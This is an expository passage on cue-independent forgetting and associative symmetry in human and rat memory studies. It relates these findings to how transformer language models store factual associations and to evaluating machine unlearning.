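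Anderson and Spellman also used a design that needs no new cue. People studied blood and tomato under "red", and radish and cracker under "food". They then practised recalling blood from "red". Because radishes are red, "red" could bring radish to mind as a competitor even though people had studied it under "food". They had practised nothing under "food", but when tested with that cue, they still recalled radish less well. Anderson and Spellman concluded that competition between associations could not account for all forgetting. The design also addresses the objection from encoding specificity, because the test used the same cue that people had studied radish with.

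### Two procedures that look alike on the usual test

Retroactive inhibition, the loss of older material after new learning, could come from either process despite its name. Hulbert and Anderson (2020) call it retroactive interference and tested it with independent probes in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* In their first experiment, 32 students learned 24 pairs of words such as MOSS–NORTH, and then a second list with the same cue words and new partners, such as MOSS–DAMP. They then practised the second list by seeing MOSS, trying to say DAMP, and then seeing the right answer. Each pair got 1, 6 or 12 rounds of practice, except for a quarter that got none and served as the baseline.

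Finally, the students tried to recall the first list's words in two ways. On the same-probe test, they saw MOSS and had to say NORTH. On the independent-probe test, they saw DIRECTION–N___, a cue from neither list. Practice on the second list lowered recall of the first by 17% with the same probe and 12% with the independent one. The difference between these drops was not statistically reliable.

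The same-probe test had a weakness, because a student who remembered both NORTH and DAMP might have given the wrong one. In a second experiment, Hulbert and Anderson added the first letter of the wanted word to MOSS as well, and tested students on the first list until they had recalled every word once. They divided 64 students into two groups. One group practised recalling the second list as before, while the other reread the intact pairs the same number of times and was told not to self-quiz.

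Retrieval practice lowered recall of the first list by 14% with the same probe and 6% with the independent one. Rereading also lowered recall with the same probe, and students who reread MOSS–DAMP more often were less likely to produce NORTH from MOSS. But rereading caused no reliable decline with the independent probe, DIRECTION–N___. The two procedures would have looked similar if tested only with MOSS, and two unlearning methods could look similar in the same way if their developers test only the questions that appeared in training.

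There is good evidence that rereading causes forgetting that depends on the cue, because the difference between the two probes was clear within the rereading group (p = 0.001). The evidence that retrieval practice differs from rereading is weaker. When Hulbert and Anderson compared the groups directly, the effect of the amount of practice did not differ significantly between them, with or without the type of probe in the analysis (p = 0.23 and p = 0.17). The conclusion that they differ depends on two groups of 32, one that showed a decline and one that did not, and Hulbert and Anderson call for larger experiments.

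### How often the result holds up

Murayama and colleagues found 67 samples that used independent cues in the category procedure. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.24. It was about the same whether experimenters used a new cue like "monkey" or a studied one like "food". So forgetting generalises to independent cues on average, but the effect is significantly smaller than with the original cues.

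The overall average of 0.35 makes that gap look larger than it is, because it includes many studies in which people recalled the practised words first, a problem that independent probes largely avoid. Studies that controlled the order of recall averaged 0.22, although this group includes the independent-probe studies. A good part of the forgetting that remains after controlling the order therefore seems to persist when the cue changes.

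Individual experiments often miss such a small effect. In a third experiment, Rowland and colleagues repeated one of Anderson and Spellman's with 67 students. Some studied sheet and pyjamas under "cotton", and saddle and belt under "leather". Practising cotton–sheet should make people suppress pyjamas, and also belt, since both are clothing. Students recalled 50% of words like belt, compared with 52% when they had not studied the related category. The difference was far from statistically significant.

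This is weak evidence against inhibition, for two reasons. First, the planned comparison found no ordinary retrieval-induced forgetting in this experiment either (56% against a baseline of 52%), so the experiment had no established effect to test for spread to another cue. Second, the confidence interval for the independent-cue effect, −0.36 to 0.27, includes both zero and the pooled estimate of 0.16. Rowland and colleagues classify the result as an uninformative failure to replicate.

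Murayama and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.43 between a person's scores on the two types of word. If the true effect is 0.16, a rough calculation using that correlation shows that an experiment would need about 350 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 67 people, the chance is a little under one in four. Most experiments of this kind have far fewer than 350 people, so we should expect a mixture of significant and nonsignificant results even if the effect is real.

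The average may be too high, because researchers rarely publish null results. Murayama and colleagues calculate that it would take more than 56,000 unpublished null results to cancel the overall effect of retrieval-induced forgetting. But they based that calculation on all 512 samples, so it doesn't show how many would cancel the effect in the 67 samples with independent cues.

### Forgetting on purpose

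In the experiments so far, people forgot words as a side effect of recalling or rereading others. The *think/no-think* procedure is closer to unlearning because it targets particular memories. People learn pairs of words and then repeatedly see the first word of some pairs. They must think of the partner for some of these pairs and keep it out of mind for others. The remaining pairs do not appear in this phase and provide the baseline. Someone who has learned MOSS–NORTH and kept NORTH out of mind would then try to recall it from MOSS, and also from DIRECTION–N___.

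*Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combines 500 effects from 120 studies. Recall of the suppressed words was about 6% below baseline with the original cue and 5–6% below it with independent probes. On recognition tests, the loss was 2–4%. Some attempts to find the effect have failed, and the results varied so widely that the average poorly predicts the result of a new experiment.

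Part of the variation comes from how people keep the word out of mind. Some experimenters ask them to think of something else whenever they see MOSS. This *thought substitution* increased forgetting with the original cue but reduced it with independent probes. Hulbert and Anderson cite two studies with a similar split. Direct suppression, in which people stop the memory without replacing it, caused forgetting with both kinds of cue, whereas substitution did not reliably cause forgetting with the independent cue. Learning a substitute for NORTH seems to work much like rereading MOSS–DAMP. Refusal training resembles substitution in form, since it teaches a model another response to the same question.

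An instruction to forget can also leave a memory fully recognisable, so deliberate forgetting does not always extend beyond the original cue. In *list-method directed forgetting*, people study a list, hear that they can forget it, and then study another. Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), in *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, report that people later recall fewer words from the first list than if they had expected a test on it. The loss usually shrinks or disappears when they only have to recognise the words. One explanation is that the instruction makes the list as a whole harder to access without affecting the memory of each word.

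### Covert cues and changed contexts

A probe is independent only if people rely on it alone. Someone who sees "monkey" after studying a list of fruits may guess that the answer is a fruit, silently use "fruit" as a cue, and think of orange instead of the answer. Gino Camp, Timothy Perfect and their colleagues have raised this objection, known as *covert cueing*. If it is right, forgetting with an independent probe could still be ordinary blocking through the original cue. In 2007, Camp and colleagues also reported no forgetting with independent cues specific to each word.

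Anderson replied that covert cueing should hide the effect rather than create it. A person who thinks of "fruit" as well as "monkey" has two cues for banana, and he argued that the extra cue should help words like banana more than the baseline words. This reply works only if the second cue helps more than it blocks, which a supporter of blocking need not accept. If people's search strategies produced the effect, it should also vary with the type of test, but Murayama and colleagues found that it was nearly the same whether the independent cue pointed to a single word (0.16) or to a whole category (0.18).

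The rereading group in Hulbert and Anderson's experiment provides a better check for covert cueing. Rereading MOSS–DAMP made NORTH harder to recall from MOSS. If students had been covertly using MOSS when they saw DIRECTION–N___, rereading should have made NORTH harder to recall on that test too, but it did not reliably do so. Covert cueing could still explain the results if retrieval practice made students more likely than rereading did to think back to MOSS, but nothing in the experiment suggests this. The rereading group was small, so some covert cueing could have gone unnoticed.

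In 2013, Tanya Jonker, Paul Seli and Colin MacLeod proposed an explanation that needs neither inhibition nor blocking. They argued that people's mental context changes between study and practice. At the test, "fruit" reminds people of the practice phase, where they saw it most recently and where banana did not appear. "Drinks" appeared only in the study phase, so it reminds them of that phase and they recall rum. The account could also explain why rereading causes so little forgetting in the category experiments, if rereading changes the context less than recalling does.

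Researchers can test the context account by having people practise words that were never on the list. People study some fruits, practise producing other fruits, and know that the final test covers only the studied ones, so they have good reason to think back to the study phase. Forgetting still averaged 0.29 in the 28 samples of this type that Murayama and colleagues collected. Independent probes are also a problem for the account, because a probe such as "monkey" appeared in neither phase and should not lead anyone to think back to the practice. To defend the account against forgetting with such a probe, its proponents have to add covert cueing or question the evidence. Jonker and colleagues questioned the evidence's reliability, which is not unreasonable for an average effect of 0.16.

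### Rats in a second arena

Experiments with rats avoid some of these difficulties, since a rat is unlikely to reason about which list an answer came from. Rats spend more time exploring an object that is new to them, so an experimenter can measure recognition by comparing exploration times:

$$\text{index} = \frac{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} + t_{\text{old}}}.$$

An index near zero means that the rat treats the old object as if it were new.

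Bekinschtein, Weisstaub and colleagues (2018), in *A retrieval-specific mechanism of adaptive forgetting in the mammalian brain*, let rats explore object A and then object B in the same arena. For retrieval practice, the researchers returned the rats to the arena three times with A and another object they knew from elsewhere but had never seen there. The rats preferred the other object, so they must have remembered that A belonged to this arena. Afterwards, the rats explored B as much as a new object. In two control conditions, the rats spent the practice period in their home cages or exploring other objects in the arena, and they recognised B well.

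To test for blocking, Bekinschtein and colleagues introduced another object after the practice had ended. If a strong memory of A blocked recognition of B, it should have blocked recognition of this object just as much, but the rats recognised it normally. Their memory was impaired only for B, which could have competed with A during the practice.

A second arena served as the counterpart of an independent probe. Rats explored A and B in the first arena and also B in the second, then practised on A in the first arena only. Bekinschtein and colleagues tested 11 rats with B in the first arena and 12 in the second. The rats failed to recognise B in either arena, and forgetting was practically the same in both. Practice on A had therefore done more than weaken the link between B and the first arena.

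A control experiment with eight rats suggests that a change of context does not explain this result. The rats also visited the second arena during the practice period, to keep their experience of the two arenas equal. If a change of context were the cause, they should have forgotten everything they had seen in that arena, but they still recognised an object they had met only there. Covert cueing is harder to exclude entirely, because the test showed the rat B itself, and seeing B could have reminded it of the first arena.

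Bekinschtein and colleagues used a drug to temporarily inactivate part of the rats' prefrontal cortex before the practice, which is difficult to do in people. The rats still remembered A but no longer forgot B. Retrieving A was therefore not enough to cause the forgetting, which fits inhibition better than blocking. Without the drug, the forgetting lasted at least 24 hours, but none of these experiments tested whether the rats could recover the memory of B.

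## Forward and backward recall in human memory

An independent probe such as "monkey" comes from outside the studied pair, but the pair's second word can also serve as a cue. Someone who learned MOSS–NORTH and can no longer produce NORTH from MOSS may still be able to produce MOSS from NORTH. Whether forgetting in one direction extends to the other depends on how people store a pair, which psychologists have disputed since the nineteenth century.

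### One association or two

In forward recall, a person sees the first word of a pair (A) and produces the second (B). In backward recall, they see B and produce A.

According to the hypothesis of *independent associations*, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus in 1885, studying a pair of words, A and B, creates a link from A to B and a separate link from B to A, and later experience can change either one alone. According to *associative symmetry*, which Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed in 1962, people store the pair as a single unit that they can recover from either word. Weakening the A-to-B link can leave B-to-A intact if the links are separate, but weakening a single unit should harm recall in both directions.

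For decades, researchers tried to settle the matter by comparing average forward and backward recall. Kahana reviews this work in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002). Many early experiments found better forward recall, but they often trained people by showing the first word of a pair and asking for the second. People therefore practiced producing only the second words, so those words came to mind more easily. In the 1960s, Bennet Murdock simply showed people short lists of word pairs and then tested them. Forward and backward recall were nearly identical, regardless of a pair's position in the list, the delay before the test, or whether people had seen the pair once or three times.

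Many psychologists took equal average recall in both directions as support for symmetry, but independent links could also produce equal averages. If each pair's forward and backward strengths were separate random draws from the same distribution, average recall would be the same in both directions. But whether someone recalled B from A on a particular pair would not help predict whether they could recall A from B.

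### A memory made of one matrix

Kahana makes the two hypotheses precise with a mathematical model in which each word is a vector, a list of numbers that stand for its features. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the vectors for the two words of a pair, written as columns, and let a prime turn a column into a row. The product $\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}'$ is then a square grid of numbers, a matrix. The memory $W$ is the sum of two such matrices for every pair on the list:

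$$W = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(\gamma_f\,\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}' + \gamma_b\,\mathbf{a}\mathbf{b}'\right).$$

The weights $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_b$ are the strengths of the forward and backward associations and can vary from pair to pair. Multiplying $W$ by a cue gives what the cue retrieves. Multiplying the forward term by $\mathbf{a}$ gives $\gamma_f\,\mathbf{b}(\mathbf{a}'\mathbf{a})$, which is the partner's vector multiplied by a number. Other pairs on the list add some error if their words resemble the cue. The model represents independent associations if $\gamma_f$ and $\gamma_b$ vary independently, and symmetry if they are always equal.

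As an example, take ABSENCE–HOLLOW, a pair from Kahana's experiment, and represent the words with the invented vectors $\mathbf{a} = (1, 1)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (1, -1)$. Setting both weights to ½ makes the numbers come out evenly:

$$W = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(1, -1)$, so ABSENCE retrieves HOLLOW. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, so HOLLOW retrieves ABSENCE. Now delete the forward term, leaving

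$$W_{\text{deleted}} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Forward recall now fails, since ABSENCE retrieves $(0, 0)$, which is nothing. Backward recall is intact, since HOLLOW still retrieves exactly $(1, 1)$. The deletion changed all four numbers in the matrix, none of which stored the forward association alone. Two associations can therefore be removed separately even when they share all their storage.

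A model that stores the pair as one unit first adds the two vectors and then associates the sum with itself. With the same vectors, $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$ is $(2, 0)$, and the memory is

$$U = \tfrac12(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})' = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Either word now retrieves $(2, 0)$, the whole pair. If the person loses this unit, both directions fail together.

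Even here, though, anyone who could edit the matrix could remove one direction. When multiplied out, $U$ contains the forward term $\tfrac12\mathbf{b}\mathbf{a}'$, the backward term, and a term for each word. If we subtract only the forward term, ABSENCE retrieves just itself, while HOLLOW still retrieves the whole pair. Learning a pair symmetrically therefore does not guarantee that every later change to the weights will be symmetrical. It does guarantee this in some of the other models Kahana discusses, which combine the vectors by convolution. Convolution gives the same result whichever word comes first, so there is no forward term to subtract.

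Recall can also be unequal when storage is symmetrical. Suppose that before the experiment A had five other associates and B had two. In the one-unit model, A then retrieves B along with five competitors, while B retrieves A along with only two, so backward recall, from B to A, is easier. This cue overload may explain why people recall an adjective from its noun better than the noun from its adjective, whichever word they studied first. Encoding specificity can also make recall unequal. If people store B in the sense that A gives it, as they did with whisky–WATER, B alone may be a poor cue for A.

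### Comparing the same pair twice

Since neither equal nor unequal averages can decide the question, Kahana looked at whether success in one direction goes with success in the other for the same person and the same pair. This requires testing every pair twice and sorting the results into a table with four cells. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Backward test right | Backward test wrong |
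|---|---|---|
| **Forward test right** | 50 | 10 |
| **Forward test wrong** | 10 | 30 |

*Yule's Q* measures how strongly the two results go together. If $a$ is the number of pairs that were right on both tests, $d$ the number that were wrong on both, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that were right on only one, then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}.$$

In the example, $Q = (50\times30 - 10\times10)/(50\times30 + 10\times10) = 1400/1600$, or about 0.88. If the results were independent, the cells would contain 36, 24, 24 and 16 pairs, and $Q$ would be zero. Average recall would be 60% in both directions either way, so we need the cell counts to tell the hypotheses apart.

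$Q$ ranges from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 whenever $b$ or $c$ is zero, even if one direction is much harder than the other. For example, if people recalled 60 pairs forward and only 30 backward, $Q$ would still be 1 as long as all 30 were among the 60. This is appropriate because a single stored unit can be easier to reach from one side.

Kahana warns against reading too much into the size of $Q$ by itself. People tend to recall the pairs they attended to in both directions and miss the ones they ignored, which raises $Q$ even if the forward and backward associations are independent. Lapses of attention during a test lower $Q$, and practice from the first test can affect the second. Comparing $Q$ for pairs tested in opposite directions with $Q$ for pairs tested twice in the same direction addresses these problems. If the associations are independent, $Q$ should be higher for pairs tested in the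 same direction, and if they are symmetric, it should not differ.

Fifteen students studied six lists of 12 noun pairs in the experiment, reading each pair aloud from left to right during the two seconds it was on the screen. A third of the pairs appeared once, a third three times and a third five times. After a distracting task in which they compared patterns, the students saw one word from each pair and tried to recall its partner, half of the time forward and half backward. They then repeated the distracting task and took a second test, which reversed the direction for half of the pairs in each group.

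On the first test, the students recalled 56.9% of the words forward and 56.5% backward. The average $Q$ was 0.88 for pairs tested twice in the same direction and 0.91 for pairs tested in opposite directions. Changing direction did not weaken the relationship between the two tests, as symmetry predicts. Values this high are rare in experiments with two successive tests. When people take a recognition test and then a recall test for the same word, $Q$ is typically around 0.55.

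Kahana also calculated $Q$ from all the students' results combined, and got 0.99 for the same direction and 0.97 for opposite directions. $Q$ compresses differences near its maximum. The ratio $ad/bc$, from which $Q$ can be calculated, is about 200 when $Q$ is 0.99 and about 66 when it is 0.97. So the combined data somewhat favour a stronger relationship within a direction, but combining people is known to inflate $Q$, and the averages for individual students slightly favour the opposite. Kahana concluded that the results rule out independent associations but are compatible with either a single unit or two links whose strengths are highly correlated.

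### What the first test teaches

The students in that experiment did better on the second test when it went in the same direction as the first. Kahana attributed this to practice from the first test. Aenugu and Huber (2021), in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model*, reanalysed the data and argued that this practice had made the associations look more symmetrical than they were.

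Aenugu and Huber fitted a small simulated neural network to each student's results. One setting was the correlation between how well the network learned the forward and backward links of a pair, from 0 (independent) to 1 (symmetrical). In a version that learned nothing from the first test, the best-fitting correlation averaged 0.94, close to what Kahana and a colleague had found with an earlier network. When the network learned from each successful recall, the average fell to about 0.45.

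Students who got a pair right on the first test nearly always got it right again in the same direction. The version without practice could explain this only if students had learned some pairs far better than others, and the correlation between the links then had to be high for the model to come near the results for opposite directions. Adding practice lowered the correlation because the first success could itself explain the next one. The fit also improved considerably, with a standard measure of misfit falling from an average of 9.1 to 4.6 per student, whereas adding a useless setting would lower it by about 1 at most.

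The best-fitting correlations for individual students ranged from 0 to 1. They were close to 1 for students who seemed to learn nothing from the first test, and low, sometimes zero, for students who seemed to learn from it. Recall times supported the reanalysis, because a correct first answer sped up the second when the direction stayed the same but not when it changed. Aenugu and Huber could not tell whether the first test created the asymmetry or amplified an existing one. Their reanalysis draws on the same 15 students as Kahana's results, and its estimate of 0.45 depends on the details of their network, but it weakens the case for a single stored unit even with unrelated words.

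### Words that already belong together

Kahana's pairs, such as JOURNEY–WORSHIP, were random combinations. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared unrelated pairs like baker–mountain with related ones like teacher–classroom. They reasoned that if people store a pair as one unit, practising A-to-B should also improve B-to-A, but if they store it as two links, practice should improve only A-to-B.

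In the first experiment, 32 people studied 30 related pairs and 30 unrelated pairs, then took a series of tests on all of them, alternating between forward and backward recall. After each answer, they saw the correct pair. Accuracy on unrelated pairs improved with every test. Accuracy on related pairs hardly improved from a forward test to the next backward test, but improved when the direction changed back to forward.

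Some words in this experiment belonged to two pairs, which might have caused interference, and all the pairs joined a person and a place. Popov and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered second experiment with 30 people, a wider range of relations and no shared words. Accuracy changed over the first three tests as follows.

| Pairs | From test 1 (forward) to test 2 (backward) | From test 2 (backward) to test 3 (forward) |
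|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +24 points | +8 points |
| Related | +3 points (not significant) | +9 points |

People barely improved on related pairs on the second test, though they still had room to, because they gained nine points on the third. After that, they had almost no room left to improve. They also recalled related pairs about as accurately on the backward test as on the forward test before it, so they must have learned both directions when they first studied the pairs. Only the later practice was one-sided, even though people saw both words together each time.

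Popov and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may combine related words into a single concept that depends on the order of the words. For example, a forest hunter is a kind of person, while a hunter forest would be a kind of forest. Or people may store the relation between the words, which also has a direction. The teacher's relation to the classroom is "works in", and the reverse relation is "is the workplace of".

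Every pair began with a forward test, so the results have another possible explanation. If backward recall of related pairs were always slightly harder, the added difficulty could cancel the benefit of practice on every backward test and produce the same steps, even if storage were symmetrical. Earlier research gives little reason to expect backward recall to be harder, but most of it used unrelated words. Popov and colleagues propose an experiment that could check this, in which some people would take every test in the same direction. If the links are separate, these people should do as well on their second test as people who alternate directions do on their third.

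The result matters because, as Popov and colleagues point out, much learning outside the laboratory involves meaningfully related things, while most research on symmetry has used arbitrary pairs. The fact that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" resembles teacher–classroom more than baker–mountain, since "directed" holds in only one direction. If people can strengthen one direction of such a fact without the other, they might also be able to weaken just one, but these experiments tested only strengthening.

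### Backward associations that nobody trained

People seem to form backward associations readily even when their training runs only forward. The evidence used to be less clear than it looked. In 2022, Thomas Chartier and Joël Fagot reviewed 37 studies of symmetry in people and found that nearly all might have taught the backward association by accident. Many showed both items at once, and many gave instructions suggesting that the items belonged together in either order.

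Navarro and Wasserman, in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (2025), avoided these problems by making backward associations a disadvantage. People saw a picture and chose which of two others went with it, learning from feedback over 480 trials. The pictures were either hard-to-name objects or colour patterns. For example, the right answer for object 5 was pattern 5, but the right answer for pattern 5 was object 8. On some trials, called conflict trials, people saw pattern 5 and chose between object 8 and object 5. Anyone who had learned the first pairing in both directions would be tempted to choose object 5, which was wrong.

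Twenty people who had only pairings of this kind chose correctly on 54% of conflict trials, little better than chance, and on 71% of trials without a conflict. In a second experiment with 20 other people, the first picture disappeared a second before the other two appeared, so people never saw both members of a pair at once. They chose correctly on 58% of conflict trials and 75% of the others. In each group, all but one or two people did worse on the conflict trials.

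People form the backward association without being rewarded for it, even when it leads them to make mistakes. Four pigeons showed no such effect in an earlier version of the task. Language models also differ from people in this respect, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to answer the question in reverse, which is known as the reversal curse. But Navarro and Wasserman's results don't show whether people store a single unit or form two links at the same time, and that determines whether forgetting in one direction would extend to the other.

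### Learning a new answer to an old cue

People who learn the word pair MOSS–NORTH (A–B) and then MOSS–DAMP (A–C) become worse at recalling NORTH from MOSS. They may also become worse at recalling MOSS from NORTH, the backward association. Psychologists, including Geoffrey Keppel and Benton Underwood, have studied the forgetting of backward associations since the early 1960s.

Delprato's thesis on retroactive inhibition says that researchers of the time attributed forgetting after a second list to two processes: competition between B and C during recall, and what they called unlearning, decades before the term was applied to AI. The prevailing view was that B still comes to mind while people are learning A–C, and its association with A weakens because B is now wrong. This weakening resembles gradient ascent and NPO.

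A drop in A-to-B recall alone can't distinguish between these processes. To reduce competition, researchers used tests without time pressure, typically asking people to write down both B and C for each A. Adding a backward test would separate three possibilities:

| What learning A–C does | Recall of B from A, with time to give both answers | Recall of A from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a competitor only | Little or no loss | No loss |
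| Weakens the A-to-B link only | Loss | No loss |
| Weakens a single A–B unit | Loss | Loss |

The test has to reduce competition because intact backward recall is not, by itself, evidence for separate links. Suppose the one-unit model is right and a person stores A–B and A–C as two complete units. The cue A then retrieves both B and C, which compete, while the cue B retrieves only the A–B unit. Under time pressure, the person would have trouble recalling B from A but not A from B, even though nothing has weakened the A–B unit.

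If learning a second answer, C, to a cue destroyed the memory of the first answer, B, people should tend to fail to recall B for the cues where they recall C. But in the experiments that Kahana cites, the correlation between recalling B and recalling C was close to zero. This counts against simple replacement. It doesn't exclude a weaker trade-off, because some cues are easier to remember than others, which would push the correlation up.

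In an experiment with nonsense syllables, people learned A–B pairs and then C–A pairs, so that A became the answer instead of the cue. Some practised the second list only from C to A, and others practised it in both directions. They then had to match the A and B syllables from the first list. Compared with people who had learned an unrelated second list, those who had practised in both directions matched reliably fewer pairs, while those who had practised only from C to A showed no reliable loss. We would expect this if forward and backward links were separate, because only practice in both directions trains people to answer A with C. But these comparisons with the control group don't establish that the two practice groups differ from each other.

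People also see both syllables in a matching test, so it can't show which direction of recall they have lost. The near-zero correlation between recall of B and recall of C applies only when A is the cue. To find out whether people lose the whole A–B unit or just the forward link from A to B, an experimenter has to compare A-to-B with B-to-A recall after the same people have learned A–C.

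## How a language model looks up a fact

Psychologists can only infer from a person's answers whether that person stores a pair of words as one unit or as two links. Researchers who study language models can block one part of the computation, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. They have used tests like this to trace how a model gets from a subject's name to a fact about that subject. The path matters for unlearning because it determines which other answers a change to the weights will affect.

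A transformer holds an activation for each token, and each layer in turn updates these activations. Each layer has two parts. *Attention* carries information from one token's position to another's, and the *feed-forward layer*, which many papers call an MLP, processes each position separately. Both add their output to the existing activation. In a left-to-right model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position.

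### From the name to the answer

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

First, facts about the subject build up at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues converted the activation there into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Most of this information came from the early feed-forward layers. Zeroing their output at this position cut the share of such words by about 88%, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%.

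Meanwhile, information from the words "is owned by", which express the *relation*, moves to the last position. Attention at that position then uses the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's activation. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers, so the relation arrives before the subject's attributes.

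For 68.2% of the prompts, the right answer ranked first among all words in the output of attention at the last position in at least one layer. In the subject's own activation, it ranked about 1,000th on average. Attention must therefore have selected the answer from many other attributes rather than passing on whatever was most prominent.

On this account, a model reading "Daphne Barrington is the director of" would gather whatever it has learned about her, including the title of the work, at the position of "Barrington". It would then use the words after the name to select the title. Other wordings after the name could draw on the same gathered facts, which is one reason to expect some rewordings to elicit the title even if the model never saw them in training.

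### Keys and values

To see how a feed-forward layer can store a fact, it helps to write its output as a sum over its neurons, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) does:

$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation that enters the layer. Each neuron has a *key* $\mathbf{k}_i$, which sets the pattern it responds to, and a *value* $\mathbf{v}_i$, which it adds to the activation when it responds. The function $\sigma$ uses the match between $\mathbf{x}$ and the key to set how strongly the neuron responds. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a neuron that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and whose value contains "in San Francisco". In a real model, a fact usually involves many neurons, each of which is also involved in many other facts.

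Attention also uses keys and values, but it computes them afresh from each prompt. Each position has a *query*, a key and a value. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it can attend to, then mixes the values at those positions, with closer matches contributing more. A feed-forward layer's keys and values are part of the weights, so they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

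Attention also appears to store some facts. It consists of many *heads*, each with its own weights. Geva and colleagues looked at cases where attention extracted the answer, and in 30.2% of them in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights themselves linked the subject to the answer. An unlearning method that changes only feed-forward layers could leave those links in place.

### What is well supported and what is disputed

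Newer models also select the relation late. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They looked for heads that read the subject differently when the relation changed. Removing what those heads carried from the subject to the last position changed the model's top answer in 52–67% of the prompts it had answered correctly, versus 8–12% for comparable heads chosen at random.

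The view that feed-forward layers hold facts also has broad support. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts the work on probing and editing these layers as strong evidence. But the relative importance of feed-forward layers and attention varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models and found that early feed-forward layers mattered most in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. Disrupting attention in the Qwen-based models had little effect at first, and only a stronger intervention, which removed the output of five layers in a row, supported this conclusion.

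An engineer who finds where a fact is stored may still not know where to remove it. Geva and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and others, who changed stored facts by editing weights in places other than where the usual methods had located the facts.

The dispute most relevant to unlearning is whether a fact is stored in the same place however it is worded. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) took several wordings of each fact and identified the neurons that contributed most to the answer for each wording. They scored each fact by the share of these neurons that appeared for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, three methods of finding the neurons all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. Only about 3% of the neurons recurred for these facts, and even for the consistent facts the share was below 20%.

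The cut-off between consistent and inconsistent facts is a choice, and noise in the methods could make two wordings look more different than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore also erased the neurons for one wording and tested the others. On the other wordings, the erasure scored 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones, where 1 is best. It scored only 0.34 and 0.28 on the original wording, so the low scores on the others are not all due to a failure to generalise. But erasure worked about equally well for both groups on the original wording, while on the other wordings it worked much less well for inconsistent facts.

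Erasing the neurons for every known wording raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40. It also raised the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. Trying to cover every wording this way may do a lot of other damage to the model.

### Forgetting as a failed match

If keys and values are separate, a memory can fail because the cue no longer matches the key, even though the value is intact. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that most human forgetting is of this kind. They compare keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a subject but does not contain the text about it. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people learned where on the screen each word belonged. After a longer delay, people recalled fewer locations, but they were just as precise about the ones they recalled. They also suggest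 that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values, though they call these connections speculative.

Their basic model is close to Kahana's matrix. Each experience adds the product of a value and a key to the memory, and a cue $\mathbf{q}$ retrieves a mixture of all the values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \sum_n (\mathbf{k}_n\cdot\mathbf{q})\,\mathbf{v}_n.$$

The better a key matches the cue, the more its value contributes. When many keys match, their values interfere with each other, much as memories do under cue overload.

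Ordinary training also produces such a memory. A step of gradient descent changes the weights of a layer by the product of an error signal $\mathbf{e}_n$ and the layer's input $\mathbf{x}_n$. After $N$ steps the weights are

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{e}_n\mathbf{x}_n',$$

where $W_0$ stands for the weights at the start and the prime turns a column into a row. The inputs act as keys and the corrections as values. Gershman and colleagues infer that such a layer retains information about everything it was trained on, although a cue may fail to reach it.

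In one illustration, a small network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones with about 99% accuracy. It then learned to tell T-shirts from trousers, and its accuracy on the digits fell to about 9%. The researchers multiplied the digit training's contribution to the weights by a constant greater than 1. With a large enough constant, the network could classify digits again without further training on them.

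The simulation shows that interference can hide something the weights still contain, but training can also erase things. The network stores only the sum $W$, not the separate terms. If a later step adds the opposite value under the same key, the two terms cancel and leave no trace in the final weights. To amplify the digit training, a researcher also has to know what it contributed, which is the difference between the weights before and after that training. Someone who has only the final model can't calculate this difference.

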